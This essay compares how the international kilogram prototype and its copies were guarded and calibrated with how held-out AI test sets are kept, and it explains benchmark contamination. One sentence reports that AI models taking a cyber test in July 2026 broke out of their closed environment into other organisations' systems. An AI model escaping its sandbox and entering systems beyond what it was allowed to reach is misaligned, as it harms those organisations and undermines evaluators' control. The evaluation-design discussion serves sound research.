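# Should held-out AI evaluation sets be kept the way the international kilogram was kept?

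## What was kept in the vault, and what is a held-out evaluation set?

The international prototype of the kilogram (IPK) is a cylinder of platinum and iridium, roughly the size of a golf ball. From 1889 until 20 May 2019 its mass defined the kilogram, and a treaty body near Paris, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), kept it in a vault. A held-out evaluation set is a collection of test questions for artificial intelligence (AI) models, usually stored as a computer file. Its custodian keeps the questions away from the models' developers and out of their training data, so that a model's score reflects how well it handles new questions. Both the IPK and an evaluation set lose their value if their custodian is careless, and the damage can be hard to see from outside.

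### The treaty and its three bodies

Physics World's *The evolution of the metre* (2025) recounts that the French revolutionaries, who had inherited by some estimates 250,000 local measures, defined the kilogram as the mass of a cubic decimetre of water and deposited a platinum kilogram in the National Archives in 1799. Other countries found the metric system useful but had to base their national standards on copies of the French originals. Cai (2020), in *The Case of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM)*, explains that this dependence and the unevenness of the copies held back adoption. Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in Paris on 20 May 1875 to overcome both problems.

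The treaty, which BIPM's *The Metre Convention and Annexed Regulations* reproduces with its later amendments, sets up three bodies. The Bureau (BIPM), a permanent scientific institution funded jointly by the member states, keeps the international prototypes and periodically compares national standards with them. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), whose eighteen members all come from different states, directs and supervises the Bureau. The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), made up of delegates from all the member governments, has authority over the Committee. The new metal kilogram, cast in 1879, officially replaced the one in the French archives in 1889.

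### Why one object needed a keeper and copies

Under this kind of definition, the cylinder's mass at any given moment is one kilogram. National Geographic (2018) explains that if someone filed a corner off the prototype, it would still weigh one kilogram, and kilograms everywhere else would have to adjust. If the filings came to a thousandth of the cylinder's mass, an untouched one-kilogram weight in Washington would now weigh about 1.001 kilograms. Every scale in the world would be slightly off, however well maintained. The prototype's keepers therefore had to protect it from dirt and handling as much as from theft.

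It needed copies for a more practical reason. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in *Kilogram* that it was impossible to bring every standard weight on Earth to Sèvres, the Paris suburb where the Bureau has its laboratories, even though each should in theory have been compared with the prototype itself. Countries instead kept their own one-kilogram standards at national metrology institutes, which are responsible for a country's measurement standards, and had them calibrated at intervals. The American national prototype was K20, a platinum-iridium cylinder.

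Copies also made it possible to detect changes in mass. The prototype had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, so comparing it with other objects was the only way to detect drift. The Bureau therefore stored six official copies alongside the prototype and compared them with it only rarely. Over about a century, most of the copies gained mass relative to the prototype, by around 50 micrograms on average. NIST similarly used a second cylinder, K4, to check that K20's mass was stable.

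### From a shop scale to the prototype

Most people encounter the kilogram at a shop counter. If truffles cost $1,000 a pound, a scale error of one hundredth of a pound costs the buyer or seller $10. NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* describes how these scales are checked. An inspector tests the scale with field weights, usually in steps of one, two and five pounds. Because moisture and wear change these weights, a state or local laboratory periodically compares them with its own working standards. The laboratory calibrates those standards against reference weights supplied by NIST, and the reference weights go back to NIST from time to time.

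Until 2019 the chain continued from there to France. A diagram from NIST shows the upper links, which run from stainless-steel standards at NIST to K20, then to the platinum-iridium working standards of the BIPM, and finally to the international prototype.

Calibration means finding how far an instrument or standard departs from a reference, with a stated uncertainty. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, divides calibration into two steps. Suppose the inspector puts a five-pound weight on the scale and the display shows 5.02. In the first step, the inspector compares the reading with the known weight and finds that the scale reads 0.02 pounds high at that load. In the second, the inspector uses that relation to correct later readings, so a display of 5.02 means five pounds of olives.

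No calibration is perfect, so each has an uncertainty, which JCGM's *measurement uncertainty* defines as a non-negative number describing how widely the values one might attribute to the quantity are spread, given the information used. Uncertainty accumulates down the chain. If a laboratory knows its reference weight to within 3 milligrams, and comparing another weight with it adds an independent uncertainty of 4 milligrams, the second weight has an uncertainty of 5 milligrams (the square root of 3² + 4²). A weight can never be better known than the one above it. NIST's metrologists could compare one kilogram with another to a few parts in a billion, but the relative uncertainty had grown to a few parts in ten thousand by the time they reached a one-milligram weight. In exchange, Cai observes, the equipment lower in the chain is tougher, cheaper and quicker to use.

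The arrangement depends on traceability. According to JCGM's *metrological traceability*, a result is traceable if a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations" relates it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the stated uncertainty. JCGM adds that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, or that nobody has made a mistake. For example, a shopkeeper who forgets to subtract the weight of the tub will charge the wrong price even if the scale is traceable.

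### Benchmarks and held-out items

AI has no standard like the kilogram, and researchers compare models mainly with benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the procedure, which is to split the data into a training set and a test set, let model builders do whatever they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how this procedure grew from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models, so that a new method now gains acceptance largely by beating the best existing score.

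Researchers split the data because a model can do well on its training examples simply by reproducing them. Its performance on them is weak evidence of how it will handle new examples, which is what users care about. A held-out set stands in for future questions.

Evaluators can also spoil a test set. They often adjust prompts and other settings to get a model's best performance, and if they do this on the same items they report, they choose settings that happen to suit those items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, gives a rule of thumb in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators should use 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final, reported run, without looking at them beforehand. This holds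 items out from the evaluator's own tuning. It is harder to hold items out from the developer, who builds the model, has a commercial interest in its score and may have collected much of the public internet as training data.

When that second barrier fails, the result is contamination, which means that a model has been exposed, in training or through search, to the items used to test it. Suppose a test has 100 items and a model can solve 60 per cent of items of that kind, so it should score about 60. Now suppose that 20 of the items, with their answers, were on a website included in the training data, and that the model reproduces all 20 answers. It gets those 20 right and solves 60 per cent of the other 80, which is 48, for a score of 68. The model is no better at the subject, and it would score about 60 on 100 new items.

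More generally, if *a* is the share of items the model can solve unaided and *L* is the share that leaked, the expected score is *L* + (1 − *L*)*a*, and the leak adds *L*(1 − *a*). Weak models therefore gain more than strong ones. With a fifth of the items leaked, a model that can solve 30 per cent unaided scores 44, while one that can solve 85 per cent scores 88, so the gap between them shrinks from 55 points to 44. If the items leaked to only one model, the ranking can flip. A model that can solve 60 per cent unaided would score 68 and beat a rival that can solve 65 per cent.

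An ordinary error bar does not protect against leaked items. On a 100-item test, random variation in which questions are chosen gives a standard error of about five points, so a score of 68 where one expected 60 could be luck. With 1,000 items and the same fifth leaked, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points but the score would still be eight points too high, so the larger test would make the evaluator more confident in a wrong number.

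Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, illustrate the problem with two students who both score 92 per cent, one by working through the questions and the other by having had the answer key. They define contamination more broadly than usual and divide it into five types. Direct contamination is the leak in the example above. In derivative contamination, the items stayed secret but the documents behind them did not, as with a private genomics test written from published case reports. In temporal contamination, the model is asked to predict something that had already happened when its training ended. In distributional contamination, the questions are new but follow a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer them without the intended reasoning; changing the names or numbers may then lower its score. The fifth type occurs during the test,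 when a model finds the answers on the web or in files that the evaluators left accessible.

They say a private test set prevents only the direct type. That is slightly too severe, since a model cannot find an item on the web if nobody has ever put it there. But their main point holds, and it limits what any vault can achieve. The genomics test would be compromised as soon as it was written, however well it was guarded afterwards. Isolation can also fail from the inside. Angulo and colleagues report that in July 2026, models taking a test of cyber capabilities broke out of their closed environment and into other organisations' systems.

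### A standard that could not be wrong

The largest difference between the two cases is the purpose of each object. The prototype defined the kilogram, so there was no independent value that it could fail to match. Its mass was, according to NIST's *Kilogram*, "always exactly 1 kg, even if it actually gained or lost mass". Drift was still a serious nuisance for everyone whose standards had to follow the prototype, and it helped persuade the member states to base the kilogram on a constant of nature in 2019.

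An evaluation set is a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Evaluators use it to estimate an ability that a model has or lacks regardless of which questions are in the set. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this ability the measurement construct, for instance a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and expects evaluators to justify the claim that their test measures it. That claim may be wrong because the answer key contains errors, the questions reward some other skill, or the items have leaked. The set may also have become too easy, or "saturated", so that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A regulator could write "scores above 80 on this set" into a rule, and the set would then be right by definition for the purposes of that rule. But if the questions leaked,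 the rule would sort models by what they had seen.

This changes what a custodian has to guard against. Looking at a photograph of the prototype didn't alter the kilogram, but a photograph of the questions may be enough to ruin a test. Extra copies of the cylinder made drift easier to detect, while every extra copy of a question file is another place it can leak from. A test set is easier to look after in one respect, because its custodian can retire it and commission new questions, whereas swapping the prototype for another cylinder would have changed the definition of the kilogram.

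NIST (2026), the keeper of K20, announced in July a programme that tests volunteered AI models on data their developers cannot see. How much evaluators can learn from the way the kilogram was kept depends on which of five features carry over to a sample of questions, which can be wrong, leaked or too easy. Access was restricted, and nobody entered the vault without the Committee's authority. Use was graded, with working standards used for everyday calibrations to spare the prototype. National prototypes went back to the BIPM periodically for recalibration, and institutes compared their measurements to see how far they differed. The Bureau itself was a permanent secretariat, with its own laboratories and a budget from the member states.

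## How was the kilogram prototype guarded, and how were its copies checked?

Article 8 of the Metre Convention, in the text published by the BIPM, requires the international prototypes and their official copies to be kept at the Bureau and reserves access to their vault "solely to the International Committee". Under Article 18 of the annexed Regulations, even the Bureau's director may enter only if the Committee has passed a resolution allowing it and at least one Committee member is present.

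The director, the Committee's president, and the director of the French national archives each hold one of the three keys needed to open the vault. The first two must come from different countries, so no government can open the vault alone. Undark's *Revamping the Kilogram for the Quantum Age* (2019) describes a locked safe inside a climate-controlled vault. The physicist Richard Davis, who showed the magazine's reporter round the building, would not say which room it was in.

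According to Davis (2003), in *The SI unit of mass*, the prototype sits in the safe under three glass bells and each of the six official copies under two. The third bell dates from 1889, when the Bureau tried to store the prototype in a partial vacuum, an experiment it never repeated. Unlike the prototype, the copies are engraved with numbers or other marks.

Article 18 ends by requiring the Bureau to use only standards of the same rank as the national prototypes for its ordinary comparisons. In 1889 the Bureau received two such cylinders as its first working standards. The rule spared the international prototype from wear, but it also meant the Bureau could seldom check anything against it. The Bureau took the prototype out for comparisons in 1889, between 1939 and 1946, between 1988 and 1992, and in 2014. Between those comparisons, it had to work out from indirect evidence whether the masses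 of its working standards had changed since it last measured them.

### The periodic verifications

The Convention sets no interval for the periodic comparisons of national standards. Davis describes three rounds. In the first, from 1899 to 1911, the Bureau left the prototype in its vault and checked 25 numbered cylinders against the average of a group that agreed well with one another. It issued a new certificate only if a cylinder's mass had changed by more than 50 micrograms (µg), or 50 billionths of a kilogram. One cylinder was obviously damaged, and only two of the others had changed by as much as 50 µg. In the Bureau's anniversary history of 1927, Guillaume extrapolated from such results that the kilogram would stay stable to within 10 µg, or one part in 100 million, for 10,000 years.

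In 1939 the Bureau began comparing the prototype with its official copies, and the results first suggested that the prototype might have lost some tens of micrograms since 1889. The war interrupted the work, and staff used the time to develop a cleaning method, rubbing the cylinder with a chamois soaked in solvent and then washing it with steam. They cleaned the prototype and copies before the comparisons resumed in 1946, but did not measure how much mass the cleaning removed, so it was hard to tell how much the cylinders themselves had changed. The 1946 results made it less clear that the prototype had lost mass. The Bureau then recalled the national prototypes and measured them between 1947 and 1954. Four of those certified in 1889 seemed to have gained more than 30 µg, for no apparent reason.

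By the third verification, from 1988 to 1992, the Bureau had balances repeatable to about 1 µg, compared with about 6 µg in the 1880s, and could now measure the effect of cleaning. Many cylinders gained 1 to 2 µg a month for several months after a wash, then about a tenth as much per month. Since the prototype gathered dirt too, the Committee had to decide when its mass defined the kilogram. It chose the mass just after cleaning and washing by the Bureau's method, so the definition now depended on a written procedure as well as an object.

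The results confirmed the suspicion of 1939. The official copies had gained about 50 µg relative to the prototype, and the Bureau found that 22 of 27 other cylinders had also gained mass relative to it since their first calibration. Nobody could tell whether the copies had grown heavier or the prototype lighter, because weighing one cylinder against another gives only the difference between them. Davis pointed out that no one had proposed a plausible mechanism for either change, that each official copy had at most three data points, and that the whole group might be drifting together relative to the constants of nature.

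### The American kilogram's trips to Sèvres

Member states decided for themselves when to send a national prototype back. Kubarych and Abbott (2014), in *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States*, write that K20, the American one, had no prescribed recalibration interval. Its record, with the mass the Bureau certified each time, shows how irregular the visits were:

| Year | Certified difference from 1 kg | Years since the last calibration |
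|---|---|---|
| 1889 | −39 µg | – |
| 1937 | −21 µg | 48 |
| 1948 | −19 µg | 11 |
| 1984 | −22 µg | 36 |
| 1992 | −21 µg | 8 |
| 1999 | −39 µg | 7 |
| 2010 | +6 µg | 11 |

K4, its check standard, did not go back at all until 1984.

Davis took part in that visit while working at the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor. His 1985 paper, *Recalibration of the U.S. National Prototype Kilogram*, describes how the cylinders crossed the Atlantic in the passenger cabins of commercial flights. K20 travelled in a metal case, with only tissue paper and chamois between it and the clamps. It measured 1 µg below a kilogram on arrival and 22 µg below after cleaning. The dirt on its surface therefore weighed about as much as the total change in its certified mass since 1889.

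The 1984 certificate also depended on old measurements. The Bureau weighed K20 against its two everyday working standards, K9 and K31. In 1983 it had compared those standards with K25, a cylinder it reserved for exceptional use. It had compared K25 with two official copies in 1965, and had last compared the official copies with the prototype in 1946. Every link was documented, so K20 was traceable to the prototype, but through a weighing 38 years old. The Bureau also had to assume that K25 had not changed since 1965.

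In 2010 K20 came back from Sèvres 45 µg heavier than in 1999, an unprecedented change for that cylinder. Kubarych and Abbott report that NIST had not noticed it. Its staff had been comparing K20 with K4 and a third cylinder, K79, and over those years the differences had stayed within 4 µg of their expected values. When the Bureau then measured K4 and K79, they were also heavier, by 53 and 47 µg. All three seemed to have gained nearly the same amount, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the gain. NIST could not tell when the change had happened, so it could not correct its earlier certificates. It advised laboratories doing the most accurate work to have their reference weights recalibrated, and undertook to send K20 to the Bureau more regularly.

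Owners could not avoid these trips by applying an average rate of change, because the average is a poor predictor for any one cylinder. National prototypes recalibrated between 2011 and 2020 gained an average of 0.4 µg a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 µg a year (Stock, 2021, *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*).

### The 2014 calibrations

The prototype next left its safe because governments were preparing to retire it. They planned to define the kilogram through the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in quantum physics, and the new kilogram had to match the old one. The laboratories measuring the constant therefore needed weights calibrated against the prototype with as few intermediate comparisons as possible. The Bureau called the resulting comparisons the Extraordinary Calibrations, to distinguish them from the periodic verifications. In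 the first phase it compared only its own cylinders with the prototype, and in the second it calibrated weights for the institutes involved in the redefinition. It did not recall the national prototypes in general.

Staff weighed the cylinders in December 2013, before cleaning them. They then cleaned and washed the six official copies, and finally the prototype, on 11 and 17 February 2014. The first wash took 14.7 µg off the prototype and the second 2.1 µg, a total of 16.8 µg of dirt accumulated since 1992. The copies lost between 13 and 17 µg. Two of them had a third wash, which changed their masses by less than half a microgram, so two washes were enough.

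The balance held six cylinders at a time, which make 15 pairs. It measured the difference within each pair by weighing the two alternately, seven times in all, and went through the 15 pairs twice. Staff then moved every cylinder one place along, in case position affected the reading, and repeated the whole sequence, which gave 60 differences for each group of six. Every group included two working standards, nos. 650 and 91, to link the groups.

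Measuring every pair gives more differences than necessary, and the extra ones reveal errors. If A is 3 µg heavier than B, and B is 5 µg heavier than C, then A should be 8 µg heavier than C, and a reading of 8.4 µg shows roughly how far to trust the balance. The Bureau collected 840 such differences and calculated the set of masses that fitted them best. In the preliminary weighings, repeated measurements had a standard deviation of only 0.4 µg. But differences alone can't determine the masses, because adding 10 µg to every cylinder would leave every difference unchanged. The Bureau therefore defined the mass of the freshly washed prototype as exactly 1 kg and calculated the others from it.

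The official copies had changed by an average of 1 µg relative to the prototype since 1991. At the old rate of 50 µg a century, they would have gained about 10 µg. The divergence that had worried metrologists since 1939 had apparently stopped, and nobody had established its cause. The Bureau also borrowed no. 34, which belongs to the French Academy of Sciences and had lain unused in Paris since the third verification. After washing, it too was within 1 µg of its earlier value. This was good evidence that cylinders left alone keep the same mass relative to one another, even in different buildings, though all eight could still have drifted together.

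The cylinders in regular use had changed more. The two reserved for special use, nos. 25 and 73, had lost 18 and 33 µg relative to the prototype. *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition* (Stock, 2015) reports losses of 18 to 88 µg across all the working standards. This made the Bureau's as-maintained mass unit, the kilogram as represented by these standards, wrong. The Bureau had been assigning masses 35 µg too high, while estimating the unit's standard uncertainty at 7 µg.

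The certified values were too high because the Bureau's working standards had become too light. If a standard has lost 35 µg but is still assigned its old mass, anything that balances it is certified as 35 µg heavier than it is. A loss in the Bureau's standards could therefore look like a gain in a customer's, and this explains much of K20's apparent gain. PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, puts the necessary corrections at about −4 µg for calibrations in 2003, changing roughly linearly to −35 µg for those in 2013 (*Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*). Interpolating between these gives a correction of about −26 µg for 2010, more than half of K20's apparent gain. The corrected mass would be about 20 µg below a kilogram, close to K20's certified value in 1937, 1948, 1984 and 1992.

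### Why nobody saw the drift

From 1992 to 2014 the Bureau maintained its mass unit by frequently weighing its working standards, of which there were ten by the end, against one another. These comparisons gave only differences, so to calculate masses the staff had to decide which standards had changed least. According to BIPM's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2015), Michael Stock, who led the calibrations, told the CIPM's advisory committee on mass that the staff chose as references the pair of standards that made the whole set look most stable.

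Suppose that three standards have lost 20, 30 and 60 µg. Weighing them against each other shows that the second has lost 10 µg relative to the first, and the third 40 µg. If the staff assume the first is stable, they record losses of 0, 10 and 40 µg. These figures agree with every weighing, but the mass unit is off by 20 µg. In general, if each standard *i* has changed by *d*ᵢ, the comparisons give only the differences *d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ, so any change that all the standards share cancels out. More weighings or better balances would measure the differences more exactly but would not reveal the shared change. Stock wrote in his slides that the Bureau had noticed the relative drift within the set but not the common drift, because the prototype was not available.

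Nos. 25 and 73 should have provided some protection. The Bureau relied on no. 25 to catch drift. Davis explained in 2003 that the everyday standards took their values from no. 25, on the assumption that cleaning restored it to its 1992 mass. But cleaning removes dirt and cannot replace metal that has worn away, and by 2014 no. 25 had lost 18 µg.

Comparisons between countries did not expose the problem either. BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (2014) compares national institutes' measurements of the same kind of stainless-steel kilogram. It found that they agreed well and took this as evidence that mass measurement was uniform around the world. But the institutes had all inherited the Bureau's errors by calibrating their prototypes there. On average their values were 9.8 µg below the Bureau's own. Some of that gap may have come from the drift, since an institute with an older calibration would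 have inherited less of it. When the experts discussed the matter in 2015, Alan Steele of Canada's institute asked that their recommendation refer only to "apparent world-wide uniformity". A custodian of AI test questions could be misled in the same way by comparing several test sets that had all leaked, because a model's scores on them might agree closely and all be too high.

According to the BIPM minutes, Lars Nielsen, of the Danish institute DFM, was the first to identify a possible problem with the mass scale. Davis told the meeting it was a shame that Nielsen's work was only then being published. BIPM's *Report of the WGD-kg* (2015), from a working group that met two days earlier, lists a talk in which Nielsen compared predicted masses for the Bureau's cylinders with the 2014 results.

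### Tracing the loss to wear

The standards that the Bureau had used most had lost the most mass, which suggested that weighing was wearing them down. Estefanía de Mirandés, also of the Bureau, tested this by fitting four models to 546 comparisons made between 1992 and 2013. In the first, mass changed steadily with time. The second added an effect for the number of weighings, which was the same for every standard on a given balance. The third dropped the steady change and gave each standard its own rate of wear on each balance. The fourth added the steady change back to the third. The fourth matched the data most closely, but it had so many adjustable terms that she judged it to be fitting noise, so she chose the third.

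That model also suggested that one balance, the HK1000, was a cause of the drift. When de Mirandés varied the date at which wear began on that balance, the fit was best for 2004, and the Bureau had modified the balance in July 2004. In the model, the drift nearly stopped in 2010, when the HK1000 went out of service. The Bureau used the model to calculate corrections for its past certificates, with an uncertainty of 3 µg.

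Carl Williams of NIST objected that this figure left out the disagreement among the models, which de Mirandés put at 17 µg. The Bureau's director, Martin Milton, replied that including it would have made the error in the mass unit look insignificant, when he was sure the error was real. His argument is weak because the direct weighings against the prototype had already established the error in 2014, and the model was needed only to estimate how it had built up over the years before. Walter Bich of Italy's institute argued more convincingly that the four models were too alike for the spread among them to measure the real uncertainty.

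Later data supported the idea of wear but not all of the 2015 account. *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016* (De Mirandés, 2016) found that the most heavily used standards were still losing mass after the HK1000 had gone. De Mirandés attributed most of this to another balance, the M_one, which seemed to wear them at a similar rate. A third balance, the Metrotec, appeared not to wear them even though the Bureau had used it for far more weighings, so the number of weighings was only part of the explanation. In her tables, nos. 25 and 73 had been weighed 265 and 264 times, yet by 2014 one had lost nearly twice as much mass as the other. The difference between heavily and lightly used standards was clearer. From February 2014 to November 2016, no. 42′, with more than 1,700 weighings, lost between 7 and 14 µg, depending on the model, while no. 9, with about 300, hardly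 changed.

### What the institutes had to do

By the end of 2014, the Bureau had given corrected values to the laboratories measuring the Planck constant. The error of 35 parts in a billion, or 35 µg in a kilogram, mattered a great deal to them because the conditions for the redefinition required at least one measurement good to 20 parts in a billion. It was negligible for most other users, since national institutes declared uncertainties of 28 to 1,850 µg for calibrating a one-kilogram weight.

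The CIPM (2015) then told all the institutes that the Bureau would update the certificates it had issued for one-kilogram standards from the start of 2003 to the end of 2013. Before 2003 the offset was too small to matter. It recommended that the institutes use the new values in future calibrations and decide for themselves what to tell their customers and which of their own certificates to correct. The CIPM left the published results of earlier international comparisons unchanged. PTB offered its most demanding customers free corrected certificates for calibrations up to five years old, and advised those with older ones to have their weights measured again. The Bureau could trace the error to the certificates it affected because it knew which standards it had used for each one, and its customers had kept similar records.

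### The tiers adopted in 2015

The Bureau also changed how it used its standards. It had graded them before, when it kept K25 in reserve in the 1980s, and the BIPM minutes speak of re-establishing a clear hierarchy. The new scheme separates the levels of use much more sharply. Stock (2017), in *Report from the BIPM mass laboratories*, sets it out as follows:

| Tier | Cylinders | How often the Bureau uses them |
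|---|---|---|
| Current use | 42′, 63, 77, 88, 97, 103 | 4 to 10 times a year |
| Limited use | 9, 31, 650 | once a year |
| Exceptional use | 25, 73, 91 | once every five years, after washing |
| Prototype and official copies | IPK, K1, 7, 8(41), 32, 43, 47 | two of the copies every ten years, on the CIPM's authority |

The Bureau's customers deal only with the bottom tier. To cut down on weighings, the Bureau now calibrates national prototypes in two batches a year instead of on demand. For each batch it uses two of the six standards, say nos. 77 and 88, and then compares them with the four it left unused, assuming that the average mass of those four has not changed. If nos. 77 and 88 have lost 3 µg relative to that average, use in the batch has probably worn them.

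This check would miss a loss of mass shared by all six, since each may be used during the year. The Bureau therefore compares them once a year with the three limited-use standards, which have not been used in the meantime. The first such comparison, in 2016, led to a correction of 2.5 µg. The limited-use standards also wear, though more slowly, so the Bureau checks them every five years against the three exceptional-use standards. Over a decade, a current-use standard is taken out between 40 and 100 times, a limited-use standard ten times and an exceptional-use standard twice. Drift caused by use should therefore show up as a growing difference between tiers. From 1992 to 2014, by contrast, the Bureau had no unworn standard regularly available for comparison.

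Dirt from the air is harder to detect, because it settles on a cylinder whether or not anyone uses it. If every tier gains 2 µg a year, the differences between them stay the same. Stock and Davidson (2020), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, acknowledge that the scheme could not detect such a gain between 2014 and 2018, because the Bureau had not washed any of the current-use or limited-use standards. The Bureau allowed for this possibility by increasing its stated uncertainty every year. In 2019 it washed the three exceptional-use standards to restore their 2014 masses. The other nine had gained about 9 µg relative to these, with an uncertainty of about 4 µg.

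That is 1.8 µg a year over five years, and the Bureau began adding it to the values of the limited-use standards. Stock reports that in February 2021 the Bureau also sent its calibration customers estimated corrections for earlier years, from 1.8 µg for 2015 to 7.2 µg for 2018. The largest correction was about a fifth of the 2014 error, and the Bureau had found the problem after five years instead of 22.

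The scheme corrects for changes in the cylinders instead of trying to prevent them. Stock (2025), in *Work program of the BIPM mass laboratories*, calls absolute stability impossible, and unnecessary provided that the Bureau measures each change correctly and adjusts the cylinder's assigned value. The second five-year check, in 2024, tested whether the assigned values were still correct. Those of the limited-use and current-use standards were 3 µg too high, within the stated uncertainty of 5 µg. The yearly allowance for dirt, by then 1.5 µg, had been slightly too large, so the Bureau cut it to 1 µg for the next five years. As of June 2025, the Bureau had not used the prototype since 2014.

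## How has an agreed value replaced the prototype since 2019?

The prototype is still in its safe, but it stopped defining the kilogram on 20 May 2019. The new definition gives the Planck constant, *h*, an exact value of 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram multiplied by a square metre and divided by a second. Other constants already define the metre and the second, so the exact value of *h* determines the size of the kilogram.

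Before the change, the prototype's mass was exact and *h* was uncertain by one part in 100 million. The CIPM's advisory committee on mass explained that the new definition moved that uncertainty to the prototype (CCM, 2019). Metrologists had matched the new kilogram to the old one, so the prototype's mass was still 1 kg, but now with a standard uncertainty of 10 µg.

Any institute that can build the apparatus can now "realize" the kilogram, which means finding the mass of an object directly from the definition, without a cylinder from Sèvres. CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) describes the two methods institutes use.

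### Two ways to make a kilogram

A Kibble balance measures mass by balancing an object's weight against the force on a current-carrying coil in a magnetic field. Operators also move the coil through the field at a measured speed and record the voltage this generates, so they do not need to know the field's strength. The mass is *m* = *UI*/*gv*, where *U* is the voltage, *I* the current, *g* the local acceleration of gravity and *v* the coil's speed. The Planck constant enters the calculation through the quantum standards used to measure *U* and *I*.

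The silicon-sphere method, formally called X-ray crystal density, amounts to counting atoms. Scientists polish a single crystal of nearly pure silicon-28 into a sphere about 94 mm across, then divide its volume by the space each atom takes up in the crystal to get the number of atoms. They multiply this number by the mass of one silicon atom, which they get from the Planck constant, and add the mass of the thin surface layer of oxide and contamination.

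AI evaluators have no such common target. A laboratory with a Kibble balance and one with a silicon sphere are trying to reproduce the same kilogram, so if their results differ by much more than their uncertainties allow, at least one has overlooked an error. Two evaluators whose question sets rank models differently may both be right, because the sets may measure different abilities.

### Why the institutes did not each issue their own kilogram

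In their 2026 report on the agreed value, Stock and Davidson recall that the eight measurements of the Planck constant available in 2017 were inconsistent, with some differing by as much as four standard uncertainties. If the stated uncertainties had been right, chance would separate a given pair that far only about once in 16,000 times, so the laboratories had overlooked something.

*Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022) reports that kilograms made with these experiments would have differed by up to 70 µg, twice the error that the Bureau found in its own mass unit in 2014. A laboratory doing the most accurate work would have got different results depending on which country calibrated its weights.

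The CCM therefore recommended in 2017 that all institutes base their calibrations on one agreed figure, the consensus value, until their experiments gave consistent results. It divided the transition into three phases. In the first, institutes still traced their standards to the prototype but included its new uncertainty of 10 µg, which raised a certificate's uncertainty from, for example, 7 µg to about 12 µg (the square root of 7² + 10²). In the second, which began on 1 February 2021, they use the consensus value. In the third, which has not begun, institutes with good enough experiments will be able to issue calibrations directly from them.

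### The third comparison

The consensus value depends on a series of key comparisons, in which institutes formally measure comparable objects and publish how far their results differ. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third and latest, CCM.M-K8.2024, which had ten participants. The BIPM and the institutes of France, Switzerland, the United States, Canada and Türkiye used Kibble balances, and China's used a similar instrument called a joule balance. The institutes of Japan, Germany and Chinese Taipei used silicon spheres.

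To enter the comparison, an institute had to be able to determine the mass of a kilogram with a standard uncertainty below 200 µg and to fit the measurements into the schedule. It also needed a peer-reviewed paper describing its experiment, with a detailed uncertainty budget and some evidence that the results were reproducible. The CCM's rules require a fresh realization for every comparison, so an institute cannot resubmit an old result.

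Kibble balances are impractical to ship to Sèvres (the Bureau's is about two metres tall), so each institute used its experiment to find the mass of one or two kilogram weights and sent those. The 18 weights were mostly platinum-iridium and stainless steel cylinders, plus a tungsten cylinder and a silicon sphere. In March and April 2025 the Bureau's staff weighed them against one another and against a reference cylinder that they had calibrated with the Bureau's working standards. They measured 468 mass differences and calculated the masses that best fitted the data.

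One American cylinder, K104, shows how this works. NIST's Kibble balance put its mass at 1 kg + 398.0 µg. NIST compared it with other standards before and after its trip to Sèvres and found that it had lost 1.2 µg. Nobody could tell when the loss occurred, so Stock and colleagues applied half of it, which gives 397.4 µg for the cylinder's time in Sèvres. Using the Bureau's working standards, they got 412.4 µg. By NIST's measurement, the Bureau's mass values were 15.0 µg too high.

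The two weights that China sent to the comparison gave results 195 µg apart, and neither the Chinese institute nor the Bureau could explain why. They agreed to withdraw the outlier, the only weight removed from the comparison.

### How much each laboratory counts

Stock and colleagues combined the results into a reference value by giving each a weight of 1/*u*², where *u* is its standard uncertainty. If *x*ᵢ is the difference that institute *i* found, the reference value is

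Σ(*x*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ²) / Σ(1/*u*ᵢ²).

They left out the result from Chinese Taipei, which is an associate of the General Conference and not a member state. The other nine work out as follows:

| Institute | Difference from the Bureau's unit (µg) | Standard uncertainty (µg) | Share of the weight | Contribution to the mean (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC (Canada) | +9.5 | 11.8 | 29.9% | +2.8 |
| NIST (United States) | −15.0 | 13.5 | 22.8% | −3.4 |
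| PTB (Germany) | −18.5 | 13.7 | 22.2% | −4.1 |
| NMIJ (Japan) | −21.5 | 21.0 | 9.4% | −2.0 |
| NIM (China) | −32.2 | 29.3 | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| BIPM | −17.8 | 36.1 | 3.2% | −0.6 |
| UME (Türkiye) | −35.9 | 36.7 | 3.1% | −1.1 |
| LNE (France) | −0.8 | 36.8 | 3.1% | 0.0 |
| METAS (Switzerland) | −51.1 | 54.1 | 1.4% | −0.7 |

The contributions add up to −10.7 µg, the published reference value, which has a standard uncertainty of 6.4 µg. Including Chinese Taipei's result, +4.0 µg with an uncertainty of 37.1 µg, would have changed the value only to −10.3 µg. That result was also hardly independent, since the institute took most of the data on its sphere from PTB.

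The results from Canada, the United States and Germany together make up three quarters of the weight in the weighted mean, and Canada's counts 21 times as much as Switzerland's. Weighting results by their stated uncertainties is the right way to combine them if those uncertainties are right, but each laboratory estimates its own. A plain average of the nine results would be −20.4 µg. Leaving out only Canada's result would move the weighted mean to −19.3 µg.

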